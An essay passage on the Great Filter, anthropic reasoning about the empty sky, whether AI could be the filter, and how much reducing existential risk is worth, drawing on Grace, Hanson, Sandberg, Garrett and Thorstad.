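With realistic numbers of planets the effect is enormous. Suppose that in an early-filter world only one civilisation ever reaches our stage, while in a late-filter world a million do. Someone who has studied the biology thinks the early filter is 99 times as likely. Under the self-indication assumption, we multiply each probability by the number of civilisations at our stage:

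$$\frac{0.01 \times 1{,}000{,}000}{0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.9999$$

The probability of a late filter has risen from 1% to 99.99%. If there is a late filter, a million civilisations have reached our stage and none has visibly spread, so humanity's chance of spreading is probably not much better than one in a million.

### Objections to counting observers

This seems a lot to learn without making any astronomical observations. If the late-filter world contains a trillion civilisations, even someone who initially gave it a one-in-a-million chance of being real would have to become almost certain of it. A hypothesis can apparently outweigh any amount of scientific evidence against it if it implies that enough people exist, and many philosophers think this is a good reason to reject the assumption.

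Ćirković, in *Is Many Likelier Than Few?*, finds the arguments for the self-indication assumption flawed or inconclusive and sees no compelling reason to accept it. *Alternatives to the self-indication assumption are doomed* (2024), however, argues that anyone who rejects the assumption must accept the doomsday argument. According to that argument, we shouldn't expect there to be many more humans in the future than there have been already, because we would then be strangely early. The self-indication assumption is popular largely because it cancels the doomsday argument, so it is awkward for its supporters that it leads to doom by Grace's argument instead.

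Another objection is that, even if the assumption is right, Grace has left out worlds that it favours just as strongly. *SIA wont doom you*, a LessWrong post, gives the example of a galaxy with no filter, where life starts slowly everywhere and a million civilisations reach our stage at about the same time, so none has had time to spread. A commenter replies that such a coincidence is very unlikely to begin with. This reply works if the coincidence starts out much less likely than the late filter. If the late filter starts at one in a hundred and the coincidence at one in ten thousand, counting observers multiplies the weight of each by a million, and the late filter is still a hundred times as likely. The post accepts that the assumption probably makes a late filter more likely overall, but says that nobody has proved this.

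Simulations may be a more serious problem. A civilisation that got past the filter could perhaps run computer simulations containing vast numbers of people whose experiences are just like ours. If these simulated people outnumber the people in the civilisations of Grace's late-filter world, the self-indication assumption favours a world where some civilisation got through. *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* develops this objection. A commenter under *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* reports that the assumption stops implying doom when they include such simulations. The objection only works for people who think such simulations are possible and that somebody would run them.

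### The rival rule

The main alternative is the self-sampling assumption, which has us reason as though we were a random member of a "reference class" of observers in whichever world is real. A world becomes more likely if observers in our position make up a larger *share* of that class, however many there are.

The result depends heavily on who belongs to the class. In the example with a million civilisations, suppose the class contains only people at our stage. They then make up 100% of the class in both worlds, so the probability of a late filter stays at 1%.

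Now suppose the class includes our descendants, and that in the early-filter world a thousand times as many people will live after us as have lived so far. People at our stage make up one in 1,001 members of the class in that world, but all of the class in the late-filter world, where nobody gets further. Being at our stage therefore lowers the odds of an early filter from 99:1 to about 0.1:1, and the probability of a late filter rises to 91%.

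We could also include creatures at earlier stages in the reference class. *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future filters*, Grace's summary of her thesis, explains that a severe filter between them and us would make people like us a tiny share of the class. Finding ourselves at our stage therefore makes it more likely that the steps from those creatures to us were easy.

In her thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter* (2010), Grace finds that the self-indication assumption and a similar rule reliably raise the estimated risk of extinction, while the effect of the self-sampling assumption varies. She argues that we don't have to settle which rule is right before becoming more worried. But how much more worried we should be depends on the rule, and self-sampling with a narrow reference class gives no extra reason for worry.

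### Whether an empty sky is surprising

Sandberg and colleagues think the silence needs no special explanation. People usually estimate the number of detectable civilisations with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, such as the rate at which stars form, the fraction of suitable planets that develop life, and how long a civilisation stays detectable. They tend to use a single best guess for each factor, as if they were certain of it.

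An example with nine factors shows why this is a mistake. Each factor could be anything from 0 to 0.2, with all values equally likely. If we use the middle value, 0.1, for every factor, the chance of a civilisation at each star is one in a billion. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars we then expect 100 civilisations, and the chance of finding none is about 4 in 10^44. If we instead let each factor vary over its whole range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time. A few very small factors are enough to make the product tiny, as in Bates's artificial forecasts of AI risk, which used the same method.

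Sandberg and colleagues did the same with the real equation. First they collected published guesses for each factor and combined them at random thousands of times. The average number of civilisations in our galaxy was 53 million, but there was still a 30% chance of fewer than one. Then they repeated the exercise using their own judgement of what scientists know. They were most uncertain about how often life begins, with a range of more than 200 powers of ten. This gave an average of 27 million civilisations, but a 52% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe.

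They took account of the lack of any sign of alien civilizations only after this. The chance that we are alone in the galaxy then rose to between 53% and 99.6%, depending on what counts as evidence. The absence of any settlement in our part of the galaxy changed it most. Failed searches for radio signals barely changed it, since astronomers can only check nearby stars for signals like ours.

They also looked at how much the silence should change our estimate of each factor. The typical estimate of how often life begins fell by a factor of between 7 and 10^37, while the typical estimate of how long a civilisation lasts fell by at most roughly half. When a product turns out smaller than expected, the factor we knew least about is usually the one we overestimated. They conclude that the silence is "only very weak evidence" about whether we will soon go extinct.

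This conclusion would change if we learned much more about biology, though Sandberg and colleagues say it holds as long as the uncertainty about the past steps exceeds about seven orders of magnitude. It would also change if we were radically uncertain whether civilisations ever become detectable. And it doesn't help anyone who accepts the self-indication assumption, because that assumption counts heavily against worlds with very few people like us, such as those where life almost never begins.

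### Whether the past steps were hard

An early filter could explain the silence if some of the steps behind us were extremely improbable. The main evidence is an argument the physicist Brandon Carter made in 1983 from the fact that humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's ten-billion-year life. If intelligent life usually evolved much faster than that, we should have appeared earlier. If it usually took about ten billion years, the match with the Sun's lifetime would be a strange coincidence, because evolution and the burning of stars are unrelated. Carter concluded that intelligent life usually takes far longer to evolve than a star lasts, and that observers find themselves only on the rare planets where it evolved in time.

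It is difficult to work out the number of hard steps from the model with the locks, in which the time left over at the end is about as long as each hard step took. In 1998, Hanson estimated seven to nine hard steps and predicted that Earth would stay habitable for only another 0.3 billion years or so. Later climate models give complex life roughly another 1.0 to 1.9 billion years. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) calculate that 1.1 billion remaining years would imply about four hard steps, while the 0.4 billion years that life took to appear would imply about twelve.

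In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) doubt that there were any hard steps. They reviewed the geological and biological evidence on five popular candidates: the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals, and *Homo sapiens*. These look like hard steps at first because each seems to have happened only once, and the gaps between them, which average 0.84 billion years, differ by only a factor of two to three.

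Mills and colleagues think the Earth may have caused the delays. If the planet had to change before its environment could support a step, even an easy step had to wait. For example, complex cells need oxygen, and Hanson had already pointed out that their earliest large fossils date from about when oxygen came to dominate the atmosphere. On this view, humans appeared late because the conditions they needed arose late. Mills and colleagues present this as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model and don't claim to have disproved that model.

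This theory should alarm anyone who accepts the rest of Hanson's argument, even though it sounds more cheerful. If evolution usually succeeds once a planet is ready, a filter in our past is much less likely. That filter could still be geological, if few planets ever go through the right changes. The sky may also be less empty than it looks. Mills and colleagues note that most people who search for alien signals aren't puzzled by the silence, because they have searched so little of the space where signals could be.

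### Whether we would see a civilisation that spreads

Hanson has since changed his explanation of the silence. He and his colleagues began with a different puzzle, which is that humanity seems to have appeared early. If life has to pass $n$ hard steps, the chance that it has done so by time $t$ rises steeply, in proportion to $t^n$. Most stars last longer than the Sun, so most advanced life should appear in the distant future. By their calculation, more than 99% of it should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and planets stay habitable for less than 50 billion years.

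"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" explains our early arrival by supposing that some civilisations spread and leave no room for new ones. Any civilisation that evolves on an empty planet must then do so before the universe fills up. The paper's model has three parameters. It estimates how often expanding civilisations appear by treating the date of humanity's arrival as typical, and how fast they expand from the fact that we can't see any. It uses the history of life on Earth to estimate how steeply the chance of a civilisation appearing rises with time.

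In the model, expanding civilisations already control 40% to 50% of the universe, and we could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. We can't see them because they travel at close to the speed of light, so they arrive soon after the first light from their expansion does. They have already taken over most of the places from which somebody could have seen them coming.

This model still has a great filter. Each expanding civilisation will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, so very few civilisations can get that far. Whether humanity should worry depends on how many civilisations reach our stage for each one that expands. Hanson and colleagues calculate that we should expect at least one other civilisation to have ever existed in our galaxy only if the chance of a civilisation going on to expand is below about one in 10,000. They assume that civilisations that don't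 expand last a million years on average. Such low chances, they write, "would bode badly for humanity's future". Finding the ruins of an alien city on a nearby planet would therefore be terrible news. But if there are no ruins, civilisations at our stage may be rare, and our own chance of expanding could be quite good.

*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) questions whether expansion would be visible at all. It accepts that civilisations which use the energy of whole galaxies are rare or absent, but argues that machines could spread unnoticed. It therefore recommends searching for weak signs of technology and for alien objects nearby, and mentions a proposal to look for such objects in images of the Moon. If the paper is right, the third premise of Hanson's argument doesn't show that no one has spread. However, nearly every civilisation would still have to choose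 quiet expansion, since even one that expanded visibly could be detected.

### What a better search would tell us

Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates*, apply the self-indication assumption to expanding civilisations. They use $q$ for the probability that a civilisation at our stage goes on to spread between galaxies, and $v$ for the speed at which it spreads. They treat the rate at which civilisations appear as almost completely unknown, and ask which values of $q$ and $v$ would leave the most civilisations like ours in parts of the universe that are still empty.

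When $q$ and $v$ are low, few civilisations spread, and those few spread slowly, so many others have time to arise. We therefore divide the probability we gave to each value of $q$ by $q$, and the probability of each speed $v$ by $v^3$, and then rescale the probabilities so they add up to one.

Suppose someone thinks humanity's chance of spreading is equally likely to be 50% or 5%. Her average is 27.5%. After the correction, the 5% is ten times as likely as the 50%, and her average falls to 9.1%. If she had been certain that the chance was 50%, the correction would not change her estimate. But if she had given just a 1% probability to a chance of one in a million, the correction would raise that probability to about 99.9%. So the assumption lowers estimates most for people who take seriously the idea that something destroys nearly everybody.

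A low chance of spreading need not mean extinction, since humanity might survive but prefer not to spread. Olson and Ord reply by splitting $q$ into the chance of surviving and the chance of spreading if we survive. If all civilisations face the same obstacles, the correction lowers our estimates of both chances, so the risk of extinction still goes up.

Astronomers can't remove the extra pessimism by searching harder. If they searched the whole sky perfectly and found nobody, the correction to the speed would disappear, but $q$ would stay as low as before. They would know that expanding civilisations are rare, but not whether this is because few civilisations arise or because few of them spread. Only a successful expansion by humanity would restore the original estimate of $q$, and that would come too late for the estimate to be useful.

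We can test this reasoning indirectly by learning how fast interstellar travel can be. Someone who starts out thinking the top speed for spreading is equally likely to be 10% or 90% of light speed should, after the correction, be 99.9% confident in the lower figure. Breakthrough Starshot, a project to send tiny spacecraft to the stars, aims for 20%. Olson and Ord say that if much higher speeds start to look practical, either the self-indication assumption or their model is wrong, and we can drop the extra pessimism about survival. If fast travel keeps proving harder than expected, we should worry more.

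### How much to raise an estimate of risk

A last invented example compares these positions using three possible worlds. In the rare-life world, almost no civilisations ever arise. In the late-filter world, they are common, but nearly all suffer an existential catastrophe before spreading. In the crowded world, they are common and many of them spread. Before looking at the sky, someone assigns these worlds probabilities of 52%, 1% and 47%. The 52% is Sandberg and colleagues' estimate of the probability that we are alone in the galaxy. She puts humanity's risk of existential catastrophe at 10% in the rare-life and crowded worlds and at almost 100% in the late-filter world.

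For the rows that use the self-indication assumption, a million civilisations reach our stage in the late-filter and crowded worlds for every one in the rare-life world.

| Assumptions | Probability of a late filter | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Before looking at the sky | 1% | 10.9% |
| The sky is empty | 1.9% | 11.7% |
| The sky is empty, but biology makes civilisations look easy (rare-life world 1%, crowded world 98%) | 50% | 55% |
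| As in the row above, with a 20% chance that we would fail to notice a crowded world | 4.6% | 14% |
| The sky is empty, and the self-indication assumption is true | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| As in the row above, with a 20% chance that we would fail to notice a crowded world | 9.6% | 19% |

The lack of any sign of alien civilizations adds, on its own, less than one percentage point to the estimate of existential risk, because the hypothesis that life is rare already explains it. It would add far more if biologists became confident that intelligent life evolves easily, but only for someone who is also confident that we would have noticed other civilizations.

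The same doubt matters even more under the self-indication assumption. If spreading civilisations leave planets like ours alone, a crowded world has as many people like us as the late-filter world does. Even a modest chance that we have overlooked such civilisations therefore lowers the risk from near certainty to 19%.

Under the self-sampling assumption, the risk stays at 11.7% if the reference class contains only people at our stage. If the class also includes a thousand times as many descendants, the risk rises to about 99%, but almost all of that increase comes from the ordinary doomsday argument rather than from the absence of visible alien civilizations.

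Few people are certain which rule is right. Suppose someone gives the self-indication assumption a 10% chance of being correct and puts the other 90% on not counting observers at all. Her estimate of the risk should rise from 10.9% to about 21% if she is sure that we would notice a crowded world, but only to about 12% if she allows a 20% chance that we would miss it.

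## Whether AI could be the Great Filter, and what a late filter would mean for effort

If a hostile AI killed its makers and then spread visibly through space, something from that planet would still have got past the Great Filter. AI may therefore be a weaker candidate for a late filter than it seems, even though many people already expect it to destroy humanity.

### Why an expanding AI would be visible

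Gregory Lewis argues from this in *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* (2015), a LessWrong post whose title abbreviates "unfriendly AI". His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. If hostile AI were the main part of the filter, it would have destroyed a great many civilisations.
2. At least some of those AIs would have gone on to expand, because more matter and energy help with almost any goal.
3. We would see the results, or the AIs would already have destroyed us too.
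4. We see nothing, and we are still here.
5. So hostile AI is not the main part of the filter.

According to *Great Filter*, the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the subject, Katja Grace seems to have noticed this first, in 2010. Bostrom had included AI in his list of candidates.

Suppose a million civilisations in the part of the universe we can see have reached our stage, and one in 100,000 of them built an AI that spread. We would expect ten such AIs, and the chance of there being none is about 1 in 22,000. But if we are the only civilisation to have reached this stage so far, we would see no such AIs even if 90% of civilisations were eventually going to be destroyed by one. So someone who believes in a late filter should think expanding AI is very rare, and someone who expects an expanding AI to destroy us should think most of the filter is behind us. The same reasoning applies to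 a friendly AI that spreads.

*SIA says AI is no big threat* explains how the self-indication assumption strengthens the argument. The assumption favours worlds with many civilisations in our position, but if we are about to build an expanding AI, we are probably the only one. Under the self-sampling assumption, the result depends on whether the reference class includes AIs. If it does, we should strongly expect not to build an expanding AI, and if it doesn't, we should strongly expect to build one.

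*Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* argues that the silence from space is somewhat comforting, because either humanity is unique or progress in AI will peter out before it causes a disaster visible across space. Only the second possibility is comforting, because if humanity is unique, no other civilization has developed AI and we can learn nothing about AI from the silence.

In *When two existential risks are better than one*, Miller (2018) argues that because at most one of the two dangers can be real, we should possibly be more optimistic if we have convincing evidence for both than if we have it for only one. As an invented example, suppose that careful researchers find convincing evidence only of real dangers, while alarmists find it for every danger, and we don't know which kind ours are. If they report only one danger, they are careful and the danger is real, but if they report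 both, they must be alarmists and we should go back to what we believed before.

### How AI might still be the filter

Lewis's argument fails if hostile AIs don't expand. In a 2026 article, Popov suggests that a rational AI would stay home, since much of the human wish to conquer space comes from a desire for prestige. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* accepts the point about prestige but replies that whether expansion is rational depends on the AI's goals. An AI that wanted to preserve knowledge or keep its options open would have good reason to send out probes. Like other explanations of the silence, Popov's has to hold in nearly every case.

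The AIs might instead spread in ways we can't detect. They could then destroy every civilisation that built them and leave the sky looking empty, but we would need to explain why they had left the Earth alone.

They might also spread too fast for anyone to see them coming, like the expanding civilisations in the model by Hanson and colleagues. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Late Great Filter Is Not Bad News* proposes something similar, and another replies that civilisations must still be very rare, because nothing has reached us from the enormous region that had time to send something. This reply seems right. Even if expanding AI is the usual fate of civilisations like ours, the steps before our stage would still have to make up most of the filter.

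Finally, the AI might be destroyed along with its makers. The astronomer Michael Garrett relies on this possibility in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024).

### Garrett's proposal

Garrett assumes that other civilisations arise in our galaxy, that they all develop AI early, and that AI advances faster than space travel. He bases the last two assumptions on what seems to be happening on Earth. He thinks superintelligence could arrive within a few decades, while a self-sustaining settlement on another planet may take many decades or centuries. AI could therefore destroy a civilisation while it still lives on only one planet, with no settlements elsewhere to survive and learn from the disaster.

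He concludes that a civilisation typically sends out radio signals for only 100 to 200 years. In his article for The Conversation, *AI may be to blame for our failure to make contact*, he puts the figure at less than 100 years, counting from 1960, when humans could first send signals between the stars, to 2040, his assumed date for superintelligence.

He then puts the lifetime $L$ into the Drake equation. He takes 0.1 for the product of the astronomical factors and another 0.1 for the factors about life and intelligence, so the number of civilisations sending signals now is

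$$N \approx 0.1 \times 0.1 \times L = 0.01L$$

With $L$ between 100 and 200, this gives one or two in the whole galaxy, and it isn't surprising that nobody has found them.

This shows only that a short lifetime is consistent with the silence. Garrett himself calls 0.1 an optimistic value for the factors about life, and says that biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude smaller. If the right figure is 0.0001, civilisations could last 100,000 years and $N$ would still be 1.

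A more serious problem is that $N$ counts only the civilisations sending signals now, but a single expansion at any time in the past could have filled the galaxy. On Garrett's figures, a new civilisation arises about every hundred years. If that rate has held for ten billion years, 100 million have arisen. He concedes that machines would be especially well suited to space travel and could spread throughout the galaxy. If one civilisation in a thousand left behind an AI that did so, there would have been 100,000 expansions.

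For AI to be the Great Filter, nearly every AI has to perish along with its makers. Garrett describes one way this could happen, in which AI-controlled weapons set off a nuclear war that destroys both the civilisation and its machines. But in his other main scenario, a superintelligence kills its makers with an engineered virus, and nothing stops that AI from spreading. We see no sign of such an AI in the sky, which is evidence against the second scenario, although Garrett counts the absence of galaxy-wide civilisations in favour of his proposal as a whole.

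### More effort or less

If something ahead of us stops nearly everyone, Hanson recommends trying harder rather than giving up. He writes that our prospects would be bleak, but knowing this "may at least help us improve our chances". Humanity might protect ecosystems even if this greatly slowed economic growth, take special care with physics experiments that could destroy the world, and build sealed refuges where some people could survive a disaster. Even a small remaining part of the filter would be worrying. In *Beware future filters*, Hanson (2010) puts the whole filter at twenty powers of ten or more, so if even a tenth of those powers lies ahead, our chance of spreading is under 1%.

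Carl Shulman makes the case for pessimism in *Future Filter Fatalism* (2012). He retells a story in which a man meets Death in Damascus, and Death says he will come for him tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, but Death knew he would go there and finds him the next day. Similarly, if almost no civilisation escapes the filter, almost none adopts a strategy that works. Our adopting a strategy is therefore strong evidence that it will fail, unless we are very unusual in adopting it.

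The two arguments can be set side by side:

| | The case for more effort | The case for less |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A late filter means some danger ahead is far greater than it looks | A late filter means almost every civilisation at our stage failed |
| Further premise | Our precautions would remove a fair share of that danger | Many of those civilisations saw the danger and took the same precautions |
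| Conclusion | Precautions achieve more than we thought | Precautions achieve almost nothing |

Both sides think the risk is high, but they disagree about whether earlier civilisations saw the danger and tried the precautions we could try. If none of them tried, we can't infer from their failure whether those precautions work.

Relatively few failed attempts would undermine the case for more effort. Suppose a thousand civilisations reached our stage and all failed, and we think a certain precaution would save one in ten. If ten of them had tried it, the chance of all ten failing would be 35%, so we could still reasonably believe our estimate. If a hundred had tried it, the chance of all of them failing would be about 1 in 38,000.

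Nobody knows how many civilisations would have tried to avoid the filter. Shulman thinks that awareness of it is probably common, and Hanson published his paper only 38 years after humanity became able, by Garrett's dating, to signal between stars. But humanity has done little about the filter since then, and other civilisations may also have noticed the danger and done little. Garrett thinks all civilisations probably misjudge how profoundly AI will affect them. If so, their failure is weaker evidence against his remedies, which are to regulate AI and to settle other planets. Otherwise, most of them presumably thought of the same remedies, and the remedies failed.

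The next table shows how much depends on this. The figures are invented, and for simplicity the catastrophe kills all eight billion people.

| Case | Risk | Share of the risk that effort removes | Fall in risk | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No late filter | 20% | A tenth | 2 points | 160 million |
| Late filter, and others tried | 99.9% | A thousandth | 0.1 points | 8 million |
| Late filter, and nobody tried | 99.9% | A tenth | 10 points | 800 million |

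In the middle row, effort roughly doubles the chance of survival, from 0.1% to 0.2%, but this gain is only a twentieth of the gain when the risk is 20% (top row). To match the top row, effort would have to remove about a fiftieth of the 99.9% risk. Even so, a project that saves eight million lives in expectation may be well worth its cost. Shulman accepts that a strategy might improve our chances and still leave us almost certain to fail.

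We also don't know whether there is a late filter. Suppose we give it a probability of 2%, which is close to the estimate for someone who has seen the empty sky but rejects the self-indication assumption. The average fall in risk is then 1.96 points if others tried and 2.16 points if nobody did, so the dispute barely affects what we should do. At a probability of 50%, the average falls are about 1 point and 6 points, and the dispute matters a great deal.

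*Late Great Filter Is Not Bad News* offers a different reason for effort. It proposes that we choose as though we were deciding for every copy of ourselves in all the universes that might exist. There are more such copies where the filter is late, so more of them would benefit from precautions, which gives late-filter worlds more weight. But every copy also gives something up to take the precautions, so if a civilisation loses more than it gains from them, having more copies only increases the total loss.

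### Which risks and which strategies

Someone who takes a late filter seriously should worry most about dangers that could stop nearly every civilisation. Asteroids and supervolcanoes are poor candidates, because some civilisations would avoid them by luck. *Great Filter* notes that the writer Scott Alexander says the same of global warming, which might stop 900 million civilisations in every billion, but the rest would reach space.

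A disaster could also kill all humans without being a filter. *Two Types of Future Filters* points out that Earth should stay habitable for about another 1.5 billion years. If the disaster spared much other life, something as advanced as us would probably evolve again, so the disaster would only cause a delay. This counts against Garrett's nuclear war as a filter, unless each new species also built AI and destroyed itself.

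Engineered diseases fit better than AI in one respect, since a virus that kills a civilisation leaves no machines to spread in its place. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) gives an example in which a million people could each end civilisation, and each has a one-in-a-billion chance of doing so in any year. Half of all civilisations would then end within about 700 years, and only one in 10^24 would last 56,000 years. But a civilisation may have time to spread into space before it ends. About 74% would survive for 300 years at the same yearly risk, and Hanson thinks small self-reproducing spacecraft seem possible within a few centuries.

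A late filter could prevent expansion into space without killing anyone. In *Beware general visible prey*, Hanson (2015) quotes the novelist Charles Stross, who points out that such a filter works against settling other planets rather than against life itself. *Two Types of Future Filters* describes a world government that bans expansion for as long as life lasts, perhaps because it fears distant colonies would become more powerful. The post leaves open whether more world government would help, since a weak government might fail to prevent a war and a strong one might forbid expansion for ever.

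Risks that are poor candidates for the Great Filter can still be dangerous. We can use past impacts to estimate the danger from asteroids, whatever the filter is. If the filter is early, as the rarity of life would suggest, hostile AI may still be the greatest danger we face.

Miller and Felton argued in 2017 that the lack of any sign of earlier civilisations should make us trust the cheapest and most promising strategies less, because those are the ones such civilisations are most likely to have tried. They recommend looking for options that earlier civilisations lacked, such as using clues from astronomical discoveries that were impossible when the universe was younger. They also suggest being slightly more willing to build a self-improving AI. Such an AI might go wrong and expand through space, so the empty sky suggests that few others have tried building one. This advice would be reckless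 if the sky is empty because life is rare.

Turchin and Yampolskiy, in *“Cheating Death in Damascus” Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, go further and propose making some choices at random, such as which technologies to develop and which to abandon. If a hundred civilisations have already failed, they suggest about seven random yes-or-no choices, which make 128 possible combinations and give at best about a 1% chance of survival. They admit that if everyone did this, the random choices might be what kills civilisations.

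They also say that the plan makes sense only for someone who is sure the filter is late. If the probability of a late filter is 2%, a 1% chance of surviving it adds at most 0.02 percentage points to the overall chance of survival. If choosing at random means giving up the ordinary precautions in the table's top row, it lowers the chance of survival by 2 points in the other 98% of cases, an expected loss nearly a hundred times as large as the gain.

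## What a small reduction in the risk is worth

Gowers's figure of eight million lives for a small reduction in extinction risk includes only people alive today. Counting future people could make it many times larger or barely change it, depending mainly on how long humanity would last if it survived the present danger.

### People alive today

Gowers gave his example after joining the advisory panel of the Mathematical AI Safety Institute. Its founder, Jacob Tsimerman, received a Fields Medal in 2026 and announced just afterwards that he was giving up mathematical research. According to Gowers, Tsimerman accepts that a treaty to slow AI down would probably do far more for safety than better mathematics, but thinks all possible help is needed.

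If the mathematicians in his example cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points, they will almost certainly save nobody, but they have a one in a thousand chance of saving everybody, so on average they save eight million people. These figures are the same whether the risk falls from 10% to 9.9% or from 50% to 49.9%.

*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) cites an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save a life from malaria. Saving eight million lives at that price would cost $40 billion, if anyone could usefully distribute that many nets. Funding the mathematicians would be a better use of money if they could achieve their reduction in risk for less than that.

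### What a society should pay

US government agencies value preventing a death at about $10 million when they set safety rules. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, points out that at this value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person ($85,000). This figure doesn't include any value for future generations. For comparison, he notes that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to Covid-19, which posed a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%, though he doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount.

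The right amount to spend also depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. In Jones's central case, AI poses a one-off 1% risk of extinction in ten years' time. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The optimal spending in his model is 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, or 8.3% if the risk is 0.5%. When he varies the assumptions at random, the average optimum is above 8%, and spending at least 1% is worthwhile in most cases. For the United States, 1% is more than $310 billion a year, according to Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2026).

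These recommendations look too high for the assumptions behind them. In the central case, spending a year's GDP lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 to each American but costs each one $85,000. The model appears to include ten years of spending in calculating the reduction in risk, but only one year in calculating the cost.

If we count the cost of all ten years, the recommendations of 8.3% and 15.8% apply to risks of 5% and 10%, and the recommended spending at a risk of 1% is zero. Surveys of AI researchers have found median answers of 5% or 10%, though the questions set no ten-year deadline. In the corrected model, the recommended spending is also zero for someone who agrees with the superforecasters, who put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%.

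Nobody knows how effective the spending would be, and Jones's figures for this are guesses. If the first few billion dollars achieve much more than later ones, some spending would be worthwhile even at a much lower risk. Jones notes that Carl Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley similarly concluded that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can justify spending large sums without giving any weight to future generations.

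*The Economics of p(doom)* asks how large a risk of extinction would be worth taking for faster economic growth. Suppose AI would raise growth from 1.75% to 30% a year but might kill everyone at once. If each doubling of consumption makes people better off by the same amount, the gamble is worth taking at a risk of up to 45%. If the benefits of extra consumption diminish faster, at a rate Growiec and Prettner consider realistic, the limit is 0.28%.

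The limit is so low because well-being in the second version has a ceiling, and people today are very close to it. The published results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times the level at which life in the model is worth nothing. If it were 20 times that level, the same calculation would give a limit of about 14%. So 0.28% is not a reliable safety limit, even for someone who accepts the rest of the model.

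Growiec and Prettner also calculate that, in the version without a ceiling, people would give up 87.5% of their consumption every year, for ever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. This is a smaller sacrifice than it sounds, because in an economy growing at 30% a year it would leave them only about seven years behind where they would otherwise have been. The share also depends less on the starting level of consumption, and falls to about 73% if today's consumption is 20 times the zero point. But this is what people would give up to remove the whole risk with certainty, so it doesn't show how much a government should pay for a project that might remove a thousandth of the risk.

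### Adding future people

Bostrom made the best-known calculation about future people in 2013. He supposed that a billion people could live on Earth at any one time for the next billion years. That makes 10^18 years of human life, or 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. He then considered reducing existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point, which is a probability of 10^-8:

$$10^{16} \times 10^{-8} = 10^{8}$$

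The reduction is therefore worth a hundred million lives in expectation. If we count only the eight billion people alive now, it is worth 80 lives.

Bostrom called his assumptions conservative because they leave out space settlement and digital minds. Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill have estimated that if humanity settled the Milky Way, its future could include 10^36 lives. But some philosophers hold that creating happy people does not make the world better, so they would ignore nearly all of these lives.

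### Thorstad's reply

David Thorstad, a philosopher, grants that future people count fully and argues that the arithmetic still goes wrong. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, starts with a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Every century that humanity survives has the same value, $v$. Every century also carries the same risk of extinction, $r$, and nothing of value happens after extinction. The chance of surviving this century is $1-r$, the chance of surviving this one and the next is $(1-r)^2$, and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

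$$v(1-r) + v(1-r)^2 + v(1-r)^3 + \dots = \frac{v(1-r)}{r}$$

The future is worth four times as much as one century if existential risk is 20% per century, and 999 times as much if the risk is 0.1%.

Now suppose a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction $f$ and leaves later risks alone. If humanity survives the century, it gets $v$ for that century and then faces the same future as before, which makes $v + v(1-r)/r$, or $v/r$ in total. The project raises the chance of getting this by $f \times r$, so its value is

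$$f r \times \frac{v}{r} = f v$$

The risk cancels out, so even a project that removes all of this century's risk is worth only $v$, the value of one century. The table shows why.

| Risk in every century | Value of surviving this century | Gain from halving this century's risk | Gain from cutting it by 0.1 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5v | 0.5v | 0.005v |
| 2% | 50v | 0.5v | 0.05v |
| 0.2% | 500v | 0.5v | 0.5v |

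Halving a high risk is much more likely to prevent extinction than halving a low one, but preventing it adds only a short future, because something else will probably kill everyone soon. These two effects exactly offset each other, so halving the risk is worth the same whether it is high or low. Cutting the risk by a fixed number of percentage points, however, is worth less when the risk is higher.

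If we assume a billion lives per century and a constant risk of 20% per century in Bostrom's example, surviving this century is worth five billion lives. Reducing the risk by 10^-8, as he considers, is then worth 50 lives instead of a hundred million. People who argue that existential risk is high have usually wanted to show that reducing it is overwhelmingly important. Thorstad, in *High Risk, Low Reward*, suggests that unless they say more, their arguments may support their opponents' view.

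Surprisingly, high risk weakens the case that reducing it slightly has astronomical value, but the value to people alive today stays the same. A percentage point of risk may also be much easier to remove when the total risk is 20% than when it is 2%.

Relaxing the model's assumptions helps the pessimist less than one might expect. Suppose later centuries are better, so that the second is worth twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on. A project that cuts this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 0.5v at a constant risk of 20% a century, but 50v at 0.2%. If value grows with the square of the number of centuries, the figures are 4.5v and nearly 50,000v. Faster growth puts more of the value in distant centuries, which a pessimist doesn't expect humanity to reach. If every century is worth the same, even a project that cut the risk by a tenth in all future centuries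 would be worth only five-ninths of v at a risk of 20%.

### Later risks, other risks and smaller populations

Thorstad also objects that Bostrom's "small" reduction isn't small. A billion years is ten million centuries. If the risk is constant, it has to be below about 1.8 in a million per century (Thorstad gives 1.6) for humanity to have even a 10^-8 chance of surviving that long. Many people who work on existential risk put this century's risk at 15% to 20%.

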